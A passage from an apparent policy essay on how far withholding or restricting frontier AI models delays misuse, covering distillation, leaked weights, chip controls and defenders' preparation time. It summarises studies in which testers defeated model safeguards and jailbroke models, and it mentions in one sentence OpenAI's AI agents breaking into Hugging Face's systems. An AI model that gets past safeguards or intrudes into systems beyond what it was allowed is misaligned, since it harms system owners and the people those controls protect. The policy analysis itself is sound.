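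Late that month, a wave of serious flaws in widely used software became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes this "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. His best guess is that more people and money were also going into repairing software. A rise in disclosed flaws could mean that attackers were getting ahead or that defenders were working faster, and we can't tell which from the number of disclosures alone.

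### Rival development

In every case so far, other developers ended the restriction by building a similar model themselves. This has become easier because the amount of computing needed has fallen steadily. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3, the general model behind R1, used about a sixth of the computing that GPT-4 had used 21 months earlier, and scored higher. A chip shortage therefore delays a developer from reaching a given level of ability for less and less time, even if the developer never gets more chips.

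Closed-weight rivals usually arrive before open-weight ones, as GPT-5.5 did. They make a restriction harder to maintain, because the first company loses customers by holding back and no longer prevents much harm. But their release does not give anyone the weights, and they may have good safeguards.

### Distillation

A developer can also catch up by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant, called Alpaca, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Alpaca was still much weaker than the best closed models.

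Many developers openly distil their own models, but disputes arise when one company distils another's model against the owner's rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders could not check its logs. Even if the count is right, it does not show how many months the companies saved. The estimates of what Soviet spying achieved have the same weakness.

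Distillation may copy some skills better than others. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in 2026 and found it far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, although it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. If closed models refuse to write exploits, developers who train on their answers will get few examples of that skill. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.3 reached a much higher level soon afterwards.

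A company can block this route almost completely by not letting the public use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Once it sells access, it can only look for suspicious accounts and close them.

### Leaked and stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights does not have to train a model. Weights have also leaked after developers gave them to outsiders. The quickest known loss was Meta's LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023, offering the weights to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online, and the company said an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

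Hackers have stolen model weights at least once. In October 2022 they broke into NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models were soon circulating on the internet. No similar theft from a leading AI laboratory seems to have become public.

The lack of a known case of a government stealing a model is weak evidence that it has not happened. The three known cases came to light because somebody posted the weights, whereas a government would have every reason to use a stolen model secretly. A historian working from American sources in 1946 would likewise have found few signs of the spies at Los Alamos. The three cases are also too few, and too different from one another, to give a yearly rate.

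### Defeated safeguards

Someone who can get a closed model to answer forbidden questions does not need its weights. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any question of a forbidden kind.

Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse rose from minutes to several hours. AISI's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The comparison also covers only two models and one subject, and companies protect some subjects better than others.

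Several hours of expert work is much shorter than the other delays measured in AI, but the two are not directly comparable. AISI's testers know far more than most people who would want to misuse a model, and an amateur might need much longer or never succeed. The company can also notice an attack, repair the weakness and close the account, so the attacker has to start again. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long an attacker with little expertise can keep misusing a well-protected model.

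Safeguards on open-weight models have not lasted. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copies, and that users can often easily train it not to refuse requests. In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards did little to prevent misuse, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, depending on the approach, while the same approaches failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI's findings on earlier open-weight models are consistent with it.

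Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude, and no company could close the attacker's account.

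## What the historical figures can say about AI safeguards

Open-weight models have usually caught up with restricted ones within months, so restricting a model mostly gives people time to prepare. Some researchers think governments should accept this and concentrate on using the time well. Others want lasting controls to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists or the best training methods from China. Their disagreement depends partly on whether AI is more like the atomic bomb, which nine countries have, or encryption software, which anyone can download.

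### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the best AI models and its wide availability, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, accepts most of the usual case for stopping the spread of dangerous models, but she doesn't think lasting restrictions would work. She agrees that these models could make devastating attacks much easier, that some people would attempt such attacks, and that nobody can yet reliably stop them.

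Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. A policy can target the most advanced models at any time, known as the frontier, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Frontier models need ever larger computers, so governments can watch the few companies that own them. But a fixed capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

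Toner still wants companies to keep new models private for a while, because this postpones the end of the buffer. Better forecasts would also let defenders start earlier. Some companies already run trials to measure how much their models help with the work of making biological weapons, and governments can get warning from a worrying result before the capability spreads. Toner suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view.

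The main weakness of her plan, as she admits, is that the buffer may be too short. Someone could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, and defenders might then get no warning. This is a realistic worry. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around a model, which directs it to the parts of a program worth attacking. An attacker can improve that software without waiting for a new model.

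### Preparing for the spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes restrictions on AI capabilities from adaptation, which reduces the harm those capabilities do once they have spread. In one of its examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can protect itself without any control over the AI model. It can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to start. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that anyone who buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

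Like Toner, they expect restrictions to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. A government trying to hold back GPT-3's abilities could have dealt with one company in 2020, but would have needed to restrict dozens of organisations by 2024.

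It is much less clear that societies can adapt in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, is more pessimistic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

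Clem Delangue disagrees. He runs Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and his company used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. But Hugging Face has engineers who can run such a model, and most hospitals don't. The company's experience shows what a well-staffed defender can do with open weights, but it doesn't refute Papadatos's argument.

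The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the decision to release a model depend on this race between attackers and defenders. By its reasoning, the same model could be acceptable to release in a country with good defences and too dangerous in one without them. That reasoning is sensible in principle, but a developer can't publish weights in only one country. Özcan and colleagues want preparation to reinforce controls on AI, not replace them, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

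### The case for lasting controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, inspectors would check that buyers still had the chips, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country. Companies would guard their models' weights and check the identity of customers who wanted help with subjects such as virology. Governments would agree to ban releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

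The best argument for restricting model weights is that nobody can recall them once they are public. A delay of several months helps against software flaws that companies can repair in that time, but much less against a disease for which a vaccine might take years. Secrecy can also delay small groups longer than other rivals. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin from published chemistry and would probably never have discovered a nerve agent itself.

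That argument works only if every capable developer withholds the same capability. In 1939 Joliot's refusal was enough to end the physicists' silence about fission, and one company that publishes its weights can likewise end an effort to withhold an AI capability. Hendrycks and colleagues think that China would cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear materials. A few large developers may cooperate for that reason, but an agreement becomes harder to maintain as more developers become able to break it.

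Tracking chips has a similar limit. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used for a model and its performance. That is good reason to expect the best models to come from the largest computers, but it does not show that a fixed capability will keep needing as much computing. Toner says export controls could limit how many companies train frontier models, but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

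Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, was more worried about China than about terrorists. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, he argued that American companies had to protect their models' weights and training methods. The weights are a file, so a thief could get the result of years of work by copying it. He thought stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger or more. He proposed isolated data centres, strict vetting and a large role for the government. He thought an American lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not.

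Aschenbrenner believed that companies could keep such secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Trading firms already protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company could keep its secrets from a superpower. They say that doing so might take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens.

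Security also can't stop a rival from finding the same method. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to pull well ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of them. He could reply that the secrets leaked, in which case better security would lengthen the gap. But it would make little difference if Chinese companies mostly worked out the methods themselves. We can't tell from the length of the gap which happened, though OpenAI seems to have matched Mythos Preview independently.

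Aschenbrenner's main historical example is Fermi's unpublished measurement of graphite. Aschenbrenner thinks that withholding it permanently misdirected the German bomb project. The example is weaker support than he suggests, because the Germans may not have needed Fermi's paper to discover their mistake.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of uranium

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical constraint on AI. The basic methods are public, and rivals can match a new capability within months, so controls could delay its spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps even ordinary paid access to closed ones.

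Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. As a precedent, they cite programs that search software for flaws far faster than people can. These have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. But they acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major shopping websites. They argue that governments tend to neglect defence because it takes money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

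One objection to applying the historical figures to AI is that AI needs chips. Robichaud noted in Asterisk in 2023 that governments could locate and observe the large clusters used to train the best models. In November 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. If uranium had been that unevenly distributed in 1945, the Soviet bomb would presumably have taken longer.

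But even a sevenfold shortage of chips doesn't delay a country for long. Mantell and Stewart say that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the fall in computing between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 is typical, the amount needed for a given level of ability also falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Together these make up a sevenfold difference, so a country with a seventh of America's computing power would match America's current AI about a year later, assuming that it devoted the same share of its chips to training and its computing power grew as fast as everyone else's.

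This is a very rough estimate, and the recent gap has been shorter than a year. Chinese companies may have concentrated their chips on training, found more efficient methods or learned from American models by distillation. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore mostly right about fixed capabilities, which is what matters for misuse by small groups. A shortage of chips is a more serious obstacle for a company or country that wants to build the next frontier model first.

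### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

No single historical case resembles AI in every respect that affects how long a secret delays others.

| Property | Best guide | What happened in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | PGP, the free encryption program | It spread abroad soon after someone posted it online |
| Number of capable searchers | V-agents | Several teams found them at around the same time |
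| Visibility of success | H5N1 papers | A talk revealed that the experiment worked before officials tried to withhold the details |
| Need for scarce materials | Soviet bomb for frontier models, centrifuges for older capabilities | Uranium and plutonium took years to get, while centrifuges gradually became easier to build |
| Tacit knowledge | Encryption software for cyberattacks, Aum Shinrikyo for biological ones | Users didn't need to understand the mathematics, but the cult struggled with practical work |
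| Commercial demand | Encryption | The controls collapsed within a decade once businesses and customers wanted it |

Copying a model's weights, like copying PGP, costs almost nothing. Bomb plans were also cheap to copy, but the Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use them, whereas someone with a model's weights can start using them on rented computers. This comparison applies only to published or stolen models. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, and no restriction in the earlier cases worked quite like that.

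AI companies are also searching in much the same way as the insecticide chemists who came across the V-agents. Making a model better at programming may make it better at attacking software too, even if nobody at the company wants a weapon. Tabun is a poorer guide, because hardly anyone outside Germany was looking for anything like it.

Companies usually announce what their models can do, so rivals learn at once what is possible, as virologists did after Fouchier's talk in Malta. Defenders also learn what to expect, which a government hiding a weapon would normally want to prevent. A developer can warn a few partners in confidence, but it can't warn every hospital without telling its rivals too. A public warning probably reveals less to rivals than it would have for tabun, since other AI companies are already trying to build better models.

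Training a frontier model takes practical skill, which can spread when employees change employers. Aschenbrenner heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent job offers to nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model. But people who download a trained model don't need that skill, just as PGP's users didn't need to understand its mathematics. To carry out a biological attack, they would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so Aum's difficulties remain relevant.

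Commercial demand makes AI very different from nuclear weapons. Few countries have nuclear weapons mainly because most decided against them, and there is little sign of companies or governments deciding against capable AI. But a company can earn money from that demand by selling access to a model while keeping its weights private. If more developers did this, unrestricted models could take longer to appear even if closed models improved just as fast.

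Cryptography is the best guide overall to how fast an AI capability will reach people who are looking for it. Attackers resemble the people who went looking for PGP, whom export controls hardly delayed, so the delay of about four years for ordinary browsers is the wrong figure for them. Hospitals and small businesses are more like the browser users, because they depend on what their suppliers provide and may be slow to adopt something better. The gap between availability and use may therefore favour attackers.

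### How much time defenders have

The time defenders get depends on when someone tells them about the capability as well as on when attackers can use it:

defenders' time = date attackers gain the capability − date defenders learn of it

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a dangerous new skill, keeps it private for three months, and then sells access to a version with safeguards. If an open-weight model matches it four to seven months after that release, the range AISI measured for cyber tasks, attackers who need an unrestricted model would get one seven to ten months after the developer finished. Defenders would have all of that time to prepare if the developer told them immediately, but only four to seven months if they learned of the model at its release.

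Theft, faster replication or a failure of the safeguards would leave less time:

| What happens | When attackers gain the capability | Time for defenders told at once | Time for defenders told at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months after release | Months 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Replication takes half as long | Months 5 to 6.5 | 5 to 6.5 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
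| A thief publishes the weights two months after release | Month 5 | 5 months | 2 months |
| An attacker gets past the safeguards on release day | Month 3 | 3 months | None |
| A thief publishes the weights two months before release | Month 1 | 1 month | None, and attackers start 2 months ahead |

These cases don't affect every attacker equally. A government that steals the weights will probably keep them to itself. Its targets then lose most of the delay, but criminals and terrorists still have to wait for an open-weight model. If a thief publishes the weights, everyone can get them. When the model stays closed, only attackers who know how to defeat the safeguards can misuse it from the first day.

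The first row may be slightly optimistic. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and so may have underestimated their abilities. Barry's later figure of six to seven months would give defenders nine to ten months if the developer told them at once.

Keeping a model private for longer doesn't necessarily give defenders more time. Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in month eight, whatever the developer does. If the developer releases its own model in month three, defenders who first hear of it then have five months to prepare. If it waits until month six, they have two. Defenders told at the start have eight months in either case. Keeping the model private for longer delays attackers only if it slows the rival, for example by preventing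 distillation, or if it keeps the closed model away from people who could defeat its safeguards.

Defenders also have trouble knowing how long they have. In the summer of 2026, SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Dennison said at the time that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. By the end of September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos on one test. Dennison may well have been right about the models then available, but a defender who took his comment as a forecast would have had less time than expected.

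Losing some of this time may matter less than the warnings suggest. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He largely kept this view after October's wave of serious software flaws, though he said he was nervous about it.

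Even seven months is barely enough for a hospital that needs six to replace its old systems. If it hears of the danger at once, it finishes at least a month early, but if it hears only at release, it could finish anywhere from one month early to two months late. Developers can't realistically brief every hospital in secret, but they can give early access to the companies that write the hospitals' software, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Those companies can use the early months to fix flaws, though hospitals remain exposed until they install the fixes.
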